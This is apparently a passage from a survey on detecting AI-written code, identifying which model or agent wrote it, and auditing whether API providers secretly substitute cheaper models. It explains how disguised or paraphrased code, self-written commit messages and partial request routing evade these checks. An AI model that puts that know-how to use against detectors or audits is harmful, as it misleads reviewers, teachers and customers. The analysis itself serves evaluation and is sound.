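On the whole AICD test, random guessing had a macro-F1 of 0.46, and all 15 trained detectors scored lower, from 0.18 to 0.43. The mix of programs in the test mostly explains how trained detectors could do worse than guessing. The scores for guessing and for always choosing the more common class imply that about 78% of the test programs belong to one class. That class is presumably human code, because the programs that every detector got wrong were all human programs that the detectors labelled as AI.

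The next table shows what this mix does to the score, using 100 programs of which 22 come from models.

| Detector | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 11 of 22 | 39 of 78 | 0.46 |
| Labels everything "human" | 0 of 22 | 0 of 78 | 0.44 |
| Flags about 90% of each kind | 20 of 22 | 70 of 78 | 0.27 |
| Labels everything "AI" | 22 of 22 | 78 of 78 | 0.18 |

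Six of the trained detectors scored exactly 0.18, so they almost certainly labelled everything "AI". The best of the 15 scored 0.43, close to the score for labelling everything "human", so it may not have learned much either. A detector that flags nearly every program gives almost no information about which ones are AI-generated, so these low scores don't mean that a user would do better by reversing the verdicts.

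General-purpose models, which had no special training on puzzles, did better. When Orel and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step, it had a macro-F1 of 0.62 on a sample of the same test. This is better than guessing but still far too low to support an accusation.

### What better training recovers

Orel and colleagues used standard training settings because they wanted to show that the benchmark works, not to get the highest score. SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, let other researchers try to do better on a very similar problem. In its 2026 task on machine-generated code, teams received 500,000 labelled puzzle solutions, 91.5% of them in Python. The organisers withheld the labels of another 500,000 programs, which included new languages and new kinds of code.

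The organisers' baseline, a detector built on CodeBERT, scored 0.31 on the secret test. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, used the same pretrained model and scored 0.74, which put them sixth of 81 teams. They gave each language equal weight in training and repeatedly left one language out to imitate the test. They also divided long programs into pieces and chose their threshold partly on programs that a simpler classifier had got wrong. They didn't measure which of these steps helped most, but the higher score shows that much of the loss came from how the baseline was trained and used. Their detector still did worse on unfamiliar languages. On a labelled part of the test, it misclassified about 14% of programs in C++ and Java and about 20% of those in JavaScript and C, which were missing from its training data.

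The choice of threshold can change a detector's score considerably. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned a general-purpose model, Gemma 3, and got a macro-F1 of 0.48 at the usual threshold of 50%. When they flagged only programs that the detector rated 100% likely to be AI-generated, the score rose to 0.70, enough for tenth place. Thenmozhi D., Adithya S and colleagues (2026) raised another system's score from 0.47 to 0.56 by recalibrating the system without further training.

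Such gains are possible if unfamiliar code raises the scores of both human and machine programs. Many human programs then score above the old threshold, even though machine programs still tend to score higher. A stricter threshold can fix this, but the user has to know how strict to make it. When Skurla and colleagues made the same change with another model, the gain was much smaller, from 0.55 to 0.56.

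Scores on familiar code were almost useless for predicting these failures. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned several sizes of the model Qwen. The smallest and largest had nearly equal macro-F1 scores on validation data, which resembled the training data (0.991 and 0.996), but scored 0.45 and 0.79 on the secret test. Berdichevsky and colleagues also found that longer or more aggressive training improved the results on familiar code but worsened them on unfamiliar code.

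Their 0.79 is roughly what a carefully trained detector can score on this test, though their official entry scored 0.73. A score of 0.74 placed sixth, so the winners scored higher.

*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports higher figures of 0.993 on validation data and 0.845 on test data. Its detector caught 94% of machine-written programs but wrongly flagged 24% of human-written ones. The results imply that the test set had equal numbers of each.

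The test used by Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026) in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* cannot have had that mix of human and machine programs. Their detector caught 88% of the machine programs, but only 22% of the programs it flagged were machine-written. Even if it had flagged every human program, this would be possible only if machine programs made up less than a quarter of the test. If they made up 22%, Chauhan and Nur's error rates would give a macro-F1 of about 0.76, similar to the other good systems.

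Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, did nearly as well with a far simpler method. They first tried classifiers based on three pretrained code models, whose macro-F1 fell from at least 0.95 on validation data to between 0.25 and 0.49 on a sample of 1,000 test programs. They then used a tiny decision tree that considered only the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in those comments that are verbs. With a few added rules, it scored 0.67 on the official test.

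One of those rules would be of little use to someone reviewing a pull request. It flags a program as AI-generated if the first line is just the name of the language, as it was in about 1% of the training programs. That line was apparently left over from the formatting of a chatbot's answer. The rule improved the score, but an agent that writes directly into a project's files would not normally leave such a line. The two comment features may not help the reviewer either, because how much a model comments depends on the prompt.

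### New models

Developers release new models every few months, so a detector soon has to classify code from models released after it was trained. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, argues that this gives every detector a limited useful life. He tested three existing detectors and eight general-purpose models on solutions to 18 programming problems. Each problem had one human solution and one from each of seven code generators.

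Two of the detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPTSniffer, labelled almost every program "AI". Because half the programs were machine-written, their accuracy was 50%, but their F1 for human code was zero, and GPTZero's was below 0.3.

These results are bad, but they don't show that newer models make detectors less accurate. The generators included ChatGPT, StarCoder and Code Llama and came from a dataset published in February 2024, so they were not meaningfully newer than the detectors. GPTSniffer, which was built specifically to recognise ChatGPT's code, failed on the ChatGPT solutions too. Djire's experiment therefore shows that detectors may fail on a new dataset even when the models in it are not new. To measure the effect of newer models, a researcher would have to test a series of them while keeping the problems and the human programs the same. The experiment also included only 18 human programs,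 so misclassifying one changes the false positive rate by more than five percentage points.

Of the general-purpose models, GPT-5-mini did best, with an F1 for human code between 0.75 and 0.95 depending on the generator. When Djire prompted it to consider the program's wording and purpose first, its F1 fell to between 0.25 and 0.40, although the same instruction helped other models. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.94 on ChatGPT's code with one prompt but stayed below 0.7 on most other generators. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 8% of the programs correctly in its test on CodeWhisperer. Reversing its verdicts would not make it a dependable detector, because its accuracy on ChatGPT's code was 50%.

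Leaving one model's code out of the training data measures the effect of an unfamiliar model more cleanly. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) did this for several models in Java, Python and Go. The detectors did best on GPT-4o, where one reached an F1 of 0.92 without training on that model's code, and worst on Llama and o3-mini. Code from a new model is evidently much easier to detect if the model writes like familiar ones, but a user can't tell from the release date alone whether it does.

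On CodeMirage, a benchmark of 210,000 samples in ten languages, fine-tuned detectors had F1 scores above 80% on code from unseen models and on paraphrased code, according to Orel and colleagues. They suggest the benchmark may be too easy, because it only tests whether code was written by a human or a machine and does not combine several kinds of change. Still, the result is evidence that a detector can work on code from an unfamiliar model if the code is otherwise familiar. By contrast, the fall from 99% to 54% in *Droid* came from a change in the kind of code.

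None of these experiments includes code from a model released in 2026. They show how much a detector's results can vary between models from 2025 and earlier, but not how it would perform on code from the agents now opening pull requests.

### Code by a person and a model together

AICD Bench also tests detectors on hybrid code. In this four-class task, the best detector, based on a model called ModernBERT, gave these verdicts:

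| True origin | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Labelled hybrid | Labelled AI made to look human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.7% | 7.4% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| AI | 2.8% | 78.1% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Hybrid | 2.2% | 58.1% | 39.1% | 0.6% |
| AI made to look human | 7.3% | 18.6% | 1.9% | 72.2% |

The detector labelled 58% of hybrid programs as entirely AI-generated and only 2% as human. It usually detected that a model had been involved, but could not determine how much a person had contributed. This is a serious weakness in courses that allow students to ask a model for corrections but not for complete solutions. The detector also found some AI involvement in 23% of the programs written entirely by people.

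Most errors on hybrid code came from one source, a set of human programs that Llama 3.3 had rewritten. In such a program, the idea may be a person's while most of the wording is the model's, so "AI" is a reasonable label for the text but the wrong one for whoever solved the problem. The detectors had not trained on this source, and they generally did worse on new sources. Averaged over all detectors, macro-F1 was 0.37 on familiar sources and 0.12 on new ones.

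A detector can distinguish human, machine and hybrid code much better when the code resembles its training data. In *Droid*, Orel and colleagues had models complete human programs, fill gaps in them or rewrite them. The human code left in the completed programs ranged from 10% to 85% of the lines. After training on such examples, the final version of their detector had a weighted F1 of about 95% across the three classes.

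Mixed authorship also makes it harder to train detectors. Some of the "human" programs in *Droid* date from after coding assistants became popular, and their authors may have used one. To reduce this problem, Orel and colleagues removed the 7% of human-labelled programs for which an earlier detector's predictions were least certain, which improved the results slightly. But the removed programs may also include unusual human code, and a detector trained without such code may be more likely to flag it as AI-generated later.

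### Code written to look human

Software can alter a copied program to hide its resemblance to the source, and models can likewise produce code that looks less like a machine's. *Droid* tests detectors on programs from models that were instructed or trained to write like people. The table shows how often several detectors caught these programs and how often they wrongly flagged human-written code.

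| Detector | Disguised AI programs caught | Human programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 10% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 48% | 16% |
| GPTSniffer | 49% | 35% |
| CoDet-M4 | 63% | 62% |
| M4 | 73% | 60% |
| DroidDetect (large version) | 92% | 2% |

The first column would be misleading without the second. M4 caught 73% of the disguised programs, but it flagged human programs almost as often. CoDet-M4 hardly distinguished between the two. GPTZero was nearly five times as likely to flag a human program as a disguised one, which is worse than random guessing. Fast-DetectGPT was the only existing detector that flagged disguised programs clearly more often than human ones, and it missed half of the disguised programs.

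DroidDetect did much better because its training included disguised programs. In AICD Bench, ModernBERT had also trained on disguised code, and it mistook only 7% of the disguised programs for human work. Orel and colleagues conclude that training on a modest number of disguised programs is enough to correct the weakness.

That conclusion holds for disguises like those in the training data. DroidDetect's test programs came from the same collection as its training programs, so its 92% figure does not show how well it would detect code with a different disguise. The same limit applied to attribution methods trained on disguised code.

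### Paraphrased reports

A student or developer who has to hand in a written explanation with their code may ask a model to polish the explanation. The rewritten text carries the rewriter's style, because a paraphrase keeps the original meaning but uses words the rewriter chose. Detectors work mainly from those words.

The toy text used earlier to explain Fast-DetectGPT shows how rewriting changes the score. Suppose a person wrote the version that scored zero. If a model then replaces every token with the most likely option, the score rises to 2.8, although the content is still the person's. If the model rewrites only half of the text this way, the score is about 1.4. Conversely, a person who puts a model's report into her own words lowers the score towards zero.

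When a second model paraphrases the first model's text, the result is still machine-written, but it reflects the second model's preferences instead of the first's. A detector that learned the first model's habits may miss it, but one that learned habits common to many models may still catch it. CodeMirage's results on paraphrased code suggest that the second case is quite common for code. In AICD Bench, the detector usually labelled rewritten human programs as AI, which is direct evidence that a model's rewriting leaves its own preferences in the code.

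Tests of AI detection in prose now routinely include disguised texts. In its task on AI-written text, PAN, a series of text forensics competitions, first gave participants one human and one machine text and asked which was human. This proved easier than the organisers had expected, even with disguised texts. They then switched to single texts, which is closer to what a teacher faces, with no second text to compare. For PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, the organisers also instructed models to change their style.

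Paraphrasing matters less for an agent's report on its own work, because nobody disputes that a machine wrote it. It matters most for an honest author with weak English who writes her own explanation and has a model correct the language. A detector may correctly find the model's style in her text and still mislead her teacher about who did the work.

### The limit for any detector

Better training can undo much of the loss described so far, but it cannot help a detector tell human and machine code apart where they do not differ. Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 that the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine output limits how well any detector can perform. For any set of programs, such as all those with more than ten comments, there is one chance that a machine's program belongs to it and another that a person's does. TV is the largest difference between these two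 chances across all possible sets. It is 0 if people and machines are equally likely to produce each program, and 1 if they never produce the same one.

A detector's flagged programs are also a set, so its recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human programs can catch no more than 21% of machine ones. Applying this limit at every possible threshold gives a ceiling for the AUC:

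AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The formula also gives a lower bound on TV from a detector's measured AUC. DetectCodeGPT's AUC of 0.91 on CodeLlama's low-temperature code implies a TV of at least 0.58, while its AUC of 0.72 at a higher temperature implies a TV of at least 0.25. The true TV may be larger in both cases, because DetectCodeGPT may not be the best possible detector.

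The failures on new kinds of code are therefore weak evidence about the ceiling. When a detector falls from 99% to 54% and then recovers after training on the new kind of code, the difference was already there, but the first version hadn't learned it. The ceiling matters more for very short pieces of code. If nearly every competent programmer would fix a crash by adding the same missing check, and an agent adds it too, the TV for that fix is close to zero and more training won't improve detection.

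Chakraborty and colleagues replied in the same year that the ceiling applies to each sample separately, and that detection improves with more samples as long as any difference remains. Suppose human and machine programs differ only in one habit, which appears in 60% of machine programs and 40% of human ones, so that TV is 0.2. If each program is judged on its own, flagging those that show the habit would catch 60% of machine programs and wrongly flag 40% of human ones.

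With 25 programs from the same source, the reviewer can count how many show the habit and flag the source if at least 13 do. This catches 85% of machine sources and wrongly flags 15% of human ones. With 100 programs and a threshold of 51, it catches 97% of machine sources and wrongly flags just under 2% of human ones.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same kind of author. Twenty-five functions in one pull request are not fully independent, because a single style instruction may affect all of them. A student's homework over a term may mix human and AI authorship. If she wrote seven programs herself and had a model write three, combining all ten makes the three harder to find.

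## Identifying the model or agent that wrote the code

A reviewer who knows that AI wrote a pull request may still need to know which model or agent wrote it. Some projects restrict particular tools, and a company that pays for a particular model may want to check that it is getting that model. Classifiers identify the source well when there are few candidates, all covered by the training data. They do much worse when the candidates are whole families of models, or when the code comes from a model missing from the training data.

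### Choosing from a short list of models

For *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 templates for C programming tasks, such as sorting an array of a given size, and filled in the blanks to make 4,000 tasks. Eight models solved them, producing 32,000 programs. The researchers' classifier, CodeT5-Authorship, uses only the half of a pretrained code model that reads input. A small added network turns that half's output into a probability for each candidate model.

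The 97.56% accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from a test with only two candidates, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, where guessing would score 50%. The result shows that even closely related models can write recognisably different code. With five candidates, one each from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, accuracy was 95.40%, compared with 20% for guessing.

Comments were an important clue. For a program that prints one sentence, GPT-4o wrote two comments and GPT-4.1 wrote none. When Bisztray and colleagues removed all comments from the code in the five-model test, another classifier's accuracy fell from 92.65% to 85.45%. That is still far above guessing, but anyone can change how a model comments by adding one line to the prompt.

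Some of the same researchers then tried to tell more models apart. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) had 20 models solve 250 web-server tasks ten times each. Random guessing would identify the right model 5% of the time. The abstract gives an accuracy of 88.5% for their classifier, but the detailed results give 86% for the same classifier and 87% for the best one. The difference may come from a faster, less precise training method, which the researchers say lowers accuracy by one to three percentage points.

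The JavaScript classifiers depended less on surface style. When a tool shortened all the names in the programs, accuracy on the 20 models fell only from 86% to 84%, and removing comments and spacing had nearly the same effect. Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that models also differ in how they structure a program and pass data through it. Whole server programs may allow more such variation than short C exercises do.

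Both studies may overstate the classifiers' accuracy, because different versions of a task can appear in both the training and test data. Each C template produced about 13 tasks on average, and each model solved every JavaScript task ten times. Tihanyi and colleagues partly addressed this by collecting 500 programs directly from OpenAI for entirely new tasks. Accuracy on five GPT models fell by only one or two points, so repeated tasks explain little of the classifiers' accuracy on those models.

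The main limitation is still that the classifier can only choose among its 20 models, even if a different model wrote the code. Tihanyi and colleagues leave unseen models, and changes in models over time, to future work.

### Model families and rare classes

AICD Bench, the large collection that also tests detectors on new kinds of code, includes a harder task. A classifier must identify the source of a program as a person or one of 11 model families, across nine programming languages. The best classifier that Orel and colleagues trained, ModernBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.33, compared with 0.06 for random guessing. The general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than guessing when asked to name the family.

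The table shows some of ModernBERT's answers.

| True source | Correctly identified | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.6% | None above 0.1% |
| OpenAI | 80.7% | Qwen (9.4%) |
| StarCoder | 36.5% | Human (47.6%) |
| Mistral | 22.5% | Granite (27.0%) |
| Gemini | 17.9% | Gemma (about 54%) |
| DeepSeek | 7.0% | StarCoder (18.4%) |

Google develops both Gemini and Gemma, so Orel and colleagues suspect that the two produce similar code because they share design and training. StarCoder was trained mainly on large amounts of human code, which may be why its programs are often mistaken for human-written ones. Code from OpenAI's models was easy to recognise partly because that family contained only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The other families were more varied, averaging about seven models each.

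The number of classes can't fully explain the low scores, though Orel and colleagues give it as the main reason. Tihanyi and colleagues' classifier chose among 20 models and was right 86% of the time. But each of their classes was a single model, and all the models solved the same tasks in one language and supplied the same number of programs. A family of models is harder to learn because it has no single style. DeepSeek's family, for example, includes both general-purpose and specialised coding models.

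Identifying the model is even harder when it is a new version. Across all the classifiers, macro-F1 averaged 0.149 on models from the training data and 0.046 on unseen models from the same families. These averages include several classifiers that learned almost nothing, so they understate what the best one can do. Still, the drop suggests that learning how one Qwen model writes helps little in recognising the next.

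High accuracy can hide a complete failure on rare classes, as the family task in the 2026 SemEval competition shows. The task had 11 classes, one for human code and ten for model families. People wrote 442,000 of the training programs, or 88.4%, while the two smallest families supplied only 2,000 each. Chauhan and Nur trained a standard classifier on this data. Its accuracy was also 88.4%, the same as the human share of the training programs, but its macro-F1 was only 0.086.

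The classifier had learned to label nearly every program "human". A classifier that always gives that label is right for 88.4% of the programs. Its F1 is 0.94 for human code and zero for each of the ten families, so its macro-F1 is 0.94 / 11, or 0.085.

Chauhan and Nur then gave more weight to mistakes on rare families during training. On validation data, this raised macro-F1 to 0.345 but lowered accuracy to 78.7%. At that accuracy, the classifier wrongly attributed between about 11% and 24% of the human programs to a model. The lower figure assumes that it misidentified every machine-written program, and the higher figure assumes that it misidentified none.

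Code from different models may also be too similar for classifiers to tell which model wrote it. Chauhan and Nur suggest that models write similar code because they learn from the same public repositories, have similar designs and, in programming contests, solve problems with few sensible solutions.

### Recognising agents by their messages

Besides code, an agent writes commit messages and a pull request description, and it decides how to divide the work into commits. In a January 2026 study of 33,580 pull requests, Ghaleb measured 41 features of each one's messages, code changes and timing. He used a classifier built from many small decision trees to identify which of five agents had written each pull request. Its average F1 score was 97.2%, but that average was weighted heavily toward Codex, and the classifier mistook 137 of Claude Code's 458 pull requests for Devin's.

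Codex writes very short commit messages, with a median of 35 characters, according to *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), published in August. This corrects Ghaleb's first study of the same pull requests, which reported that Codex stood out for its long, multi-line messages. The first study had measured how much each feature helped the classifier, but not whether Codex scored high or low on it.

The credit lines that some agents add to commit messages had also distorted one measure of writing style, the share of messages with several lines. Before Ghaleb removed the credit lines, that share was 55% for Copilot and 84% for Devin. Afterwards, it was 2% and 28%.

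For AgenTag, Ghaleb therefore removed credit lines, links to the agents' websites, standard templates and the agents' names before training. The next table shows each agent's F1 when the classifier used only descriptions and commit messages, first without these identifying marks and then with them.

| Agent | Share of pull requests | F1 without identifying marks | F1 with identifying marks |
|---|---|---|---|
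| OpenAI Codex | 64.9% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GitHub Copilot | 14.8% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Devin | 14.4% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Cursor | 4.6% | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Claude Code | 1.4% | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Codex and Copilot can be recognised by patterns that remain after their labels are removed. For example, 97% of Copilot's pull requests begin with a commit called "Initial plan". Identifying Claude Code depends much more on its credit line, partly because searching for that line was the only way to find Claude Code's pull requests for the dataset. The 0.45 is therefore the fairer estimate for a pull request whose author has deleted the line.

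The full system also uses measurements such as the number of files changed, and has a macro-F1 of 0.84. The text-only version had a macro-F1 of 0.81 in the ordinary test, but 0.74 on repositories missing from the training data and 0.75 when Ghaleb trained it on the earliest 70% of pull requests and tested it on the rest. In the last test, its F1 for identifying Claude Code was only 0.43.

AgenTag can also label a pull request as matching none of the known agents. It turns each pull request into a list of numbers and is trained to give pull requests by the same agent similar lists. It then attributes a new pull request to the agent whose average list is nearest, or to none if all the averages are too far away. Ghaleb tested this by training the system on four agents and having it pick out pull requests by the fifth. The average AUC over the five agents was 0.84, which he considers good enough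 to send a pull request for review but not to decide who wrote it.

A project can add a new agent with ten labelled examples and no retraining. In Ghaleb's test, the F1 score for agents added this way averaged 0.55, so a maintainer would want more than ten examples before relying on the result.

### When someone else writes the message

Nearly all of the information that AgenTag uses is in the text. On a more balanced sample of the pull requests, Ghaleb compared what each part could do alone:

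| What the classifier used | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.59 |
| Commit messages | 0.77 |
| Title and description | 0.83 |
| Title, description and commit messages | 0.89 |
| All text and the 41 measurements | 0.91 |
| All text, the measurements and the code changes | 0.91 |

Adding the code did not change the best result. Ghaleb concludes that agents differ more in how they describe changes than in the code they write, the opposite of what earlier studies found for human programmers.

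The studies of C and JavaScript seem to contradict this, since their classifiers recognised models from code alone. One reason for the difference may be that agents running on the same model write similar code but different messages. AgenTag's test of code was also less thorough, because it used only the first 4,000 characters of added lines and did not train its code-reading models for this task, whereas Bisztray and Tihanyi trained theirs. AgenTag's result is therefore good evidence that agents are easier to identify from text than from code, but weaker evidence that the code contains no useful traces.

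If the classifier relies on the message, it mostly identifies whoever wrote the message. Suppose a developer has Claude Code fix the crash but writes the commit message and the description herself. Doing so removes the strongest evidence of Claude Code's involvement. If she instead fixes the crash herself and asks Copilot to write the description, AgenTag may attribute her work to Copilot. Ghaleb did not test either case, but both follow from the features the classifier uses.

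Changing the style takes even less effort than rewriting the text. Ghaleb points out that a developer could ask for plain, human-like messages in a project's file of standing instructions for the agent. Some projects also combine a pull request's commits into one when they accept it, which can replace the agent's messages with a new one.

### Finding unsigned commits as agents change

In a larger study, *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) examined individual commits, which often reach a project without a pull request. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories. They removed signatures from the commits of five agents and trained detectors to distinguish these commits from human ones, but not to identify which agent wrote them.

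The best detector had an AUC of 0.86 on unfamiliar repositories. At its chosen threshold, it found half of the agents' commits, but people wrote two thirds of the commits it flagged. A current general-purpose model did not solve the problem either. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, given 16 labelled examples and no special training, had an AUC of 0.80 on a smaller sample.

Most of the signal came from the length of the commit messages. In the typical repository, Claude Code's median commit message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the AUC of their main detector fell from 0.79 to 0.54. The detector can therefore wrongly flag a person who explains a large change carefully, and it has difficulty finding an agent that writes short messages.

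The main detector was trained on commits from June 2025, and both it and its threshold were then kept fixed. In the following 14 months, it never found more than 9.1% of Claude Code's commits. Its AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78, so Claude Code's commits still tended to score higher than human ones, but few scored above the threshold.

The detector's age alone can't explain its low recall, which was already below 9.1% in July 2025, a month after training. Claude Code wrote only about 0.3% of the test commits at that time. When true cases are so rare, a threshold chosen for the best F1 tends to be strict, which probably explains much of the low recall. By August 2026, Claude Code's share had grown to 10.8%, but the detector with the old threshold found only 7.5% of Claude Code's commits. Training on all the data up to July 2026 raised that to 18.5% with the same threshold.

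The evidence of change over time is clearer for Copilot. The AUC of the June 2025 detector fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August without retraining. During the dip, fewer of Copilot's commits contained the lines that its usual workflow adds. For instance, the share with an "Initial plan" line fell from 26% in February to 9% in April. Horikawa and colleagues say this may explain the drop in AUC. If so, a change in how projects merge Copilot's work can weaken a detector even if Copilot writes the same code.

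A detector can fail almost completely on an agent missing from its training data. When Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector without Claude Code and set the threshold using the other agents, it found 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. People's commit messages have also grown longer since 2020, which narrows the difference between human and agent messages that these detectors depend on.

### Testing the service that supplies the model

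A company that pays for a model can test the service by sending it prompts and checking whether the answers fit that model. This can reveal that the provider is now using a cheaper model than advertised, such as a smaller model or a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory and computing time. The test cannot show which model wrote a pull request last month.

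Asking the model for its name is the simplest test and the easiest to defeat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that a hidden instruction usually made a model claim another identity. A quantised model also gives the same name as the original. Classifiers trained on the models' output did no better, distinguishing quantised models from their originals with about 50% accuracy.

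A more general method compares many answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the claimed model. The two sets will never be identical, because models choose tokens partly at random. Cai and colleagues therefore used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two answers from the service, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, answers match as well between the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. Answers from different models match better within each set, which makes the result larger.

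To decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and calculates MMD² again. She does this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original, she concludes that the service differs from the trusted copy.

A provider can weaken the test by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. Suppose the answer to a prompt is always a single token, either "yes" or "no". The claimed model answers "yes" 70% of the time, and the cheaper model answers "yes" 30% of the time.

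| Requests sent to the substitute | "Yes" answers from the service | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.08 |
| 20% | 62% | 0.013 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.003 |

MMD² is proportional to the square of the share of requests replaced, so replacing a tenth of them produces only a hundredth of the difference that replacing all of them would. The tester then needs many more answers to distinguish that difference from chance. In Cai and colleagues' experiments with large Llama models, the test did not detect the substitution when a quantised version answered 20% of the requests. It flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider.

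Some services also report the log-probability of each token in an answer. A tester can run the same text through her own copy of the model and compare the numbers. If her copy gives a token a probability of 62% and the service reports 48%, a different model or version may be responsible, but a gap of less than one percentage point could come from different hardware or software. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest test that uses software alone. However, the tester needs her own copy of the model, which rules out closed models, and the provider must report log-probabilities, which Anthropic did not do in March 2025.

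*API-TAIL* (2026) needs nothing from the service except the text of its answers. Its score for each answer resembles the Fast-DetectGPT score with the sign reversed, so a high score means the text is unusually improbable for the claimed model. The tester still has to calculate probabilities over the claimed model's whole vocabulary, so in practice she needs a copy of that model.

Scoring each answer separately helps detect when a provider mixes models. An honest provider may use a different temperature or a hidden system prompt, which shifts the scores of all the answers together. A substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual at any temperature. If it handles 10% of 200 requests, the tester can look for about 20 outliers instead of a small shift in the average. *API-TAIL* reports that comparison tests allowing for the same legitimate settings cannot detect substitution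 at this level.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests gateways, which pass a customer's requests on to models run by others. Its method, IRIS, uses only the returned text and chooses further queries as evidence accumulates. When 30% of requests went to another model, IRIS detected the mixture 85% of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. These figures apply to pairs of models that differ enough for IRIS to tell apart.

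However, a difference does not prove fraud. When IRIS compared providers that offered the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute to quantisation and differences in low-level software. Cai and colleagues found that even with random sampling switched off, answers from outside services never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Customers therefore have to decide beforehand which differences matter to them, since they may accept different software but not a quantised model.

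For closed models, a tester can use the developer's official service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) uses this approach to check resellers, which sell access to other companies' models. Its test detected all 155 model substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an official service with itself. With only 16 comparisons, a test with a false positive rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

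Providers willing to cooperate can make their models easier to check. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose a watermark in the short summaries of reasoning that some models show with their answers. An auditor secretly assigns a set of words to each model, and a small addition to the model makes it use those words more often in its summaries. The auditor later counts those words to see whether a summary fits the model the provider named.

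The watermark verifies which model wrote the summary, but not which model wrote the code. A provider could have the named model write the summary and a cheaper one write the code, and the watermark would still be correct. To rule that out, the provider would have to link the summary to the code or prove which models it ran, for instance with trusted hardware.

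## From a detector's score to a decision

Most of the checks described so far return a score or a flag. Neither is the probability that a machine wrote the code, because that probability also depends on how common machine-written code is among the submissions.

### How many flags are right

Bayes' rule combines a checker's error rates with the base rate, and the easiest way to follow it is to count. Suppose a checker does as well as the teachers in Wang and colleagues' survey, with 69% recall and a 22% false positive rate, and judges 1,000 submissions, of which AI wrote 100. She flags 69 of those 100 and 198 of the 900 human ones, so only 69 of her 267 flags (26%) are right. As a formula:

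share of flags that are right = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

| AI-written submissions | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 22% | 69 | 198 | 26% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 1% | 69 | 9 | 88% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 22% | 621 | 22 | 97% |

In the last row, a flag raises the probability that a submission is AI-written only from the 90% the checker already expected to 97%. She also learns little when a submission isn't flagged, since AI wrote 78% of those.

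Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, do the same calculation for a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If AI wrote 10 of 1,000 papers, 47.6% of the flags are correct. The figure rises to 90.9% with 100 AI papers and 97.5% with 300. Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning misconduct must be more likely than not. Bassett and colleagues argue that a detector score can never meet this standard, because nobody knows the base rate.

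Their numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. With those error rates, a flag is more likely right than wrong if AI wrote more than 1.1% of the papers, and a teacher may well know that the share in her class is higher than that. With the error rates from Wang and colleagues' survey, the share would have to be above 24%, which is harder to be sure of. The error rates are often more uncertain than the share, because they were measured on other students and other assignments, and detectors do worse on unfamiliar material.

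### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a flag is as evidence, whatever the base rate. It is the recall divided by the false positive rate. For the teachers, the ratio is 0.69 / 0.22, or about 3.1. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A flag raises them to about 3.1 to 9, which is again a probability of 26%.

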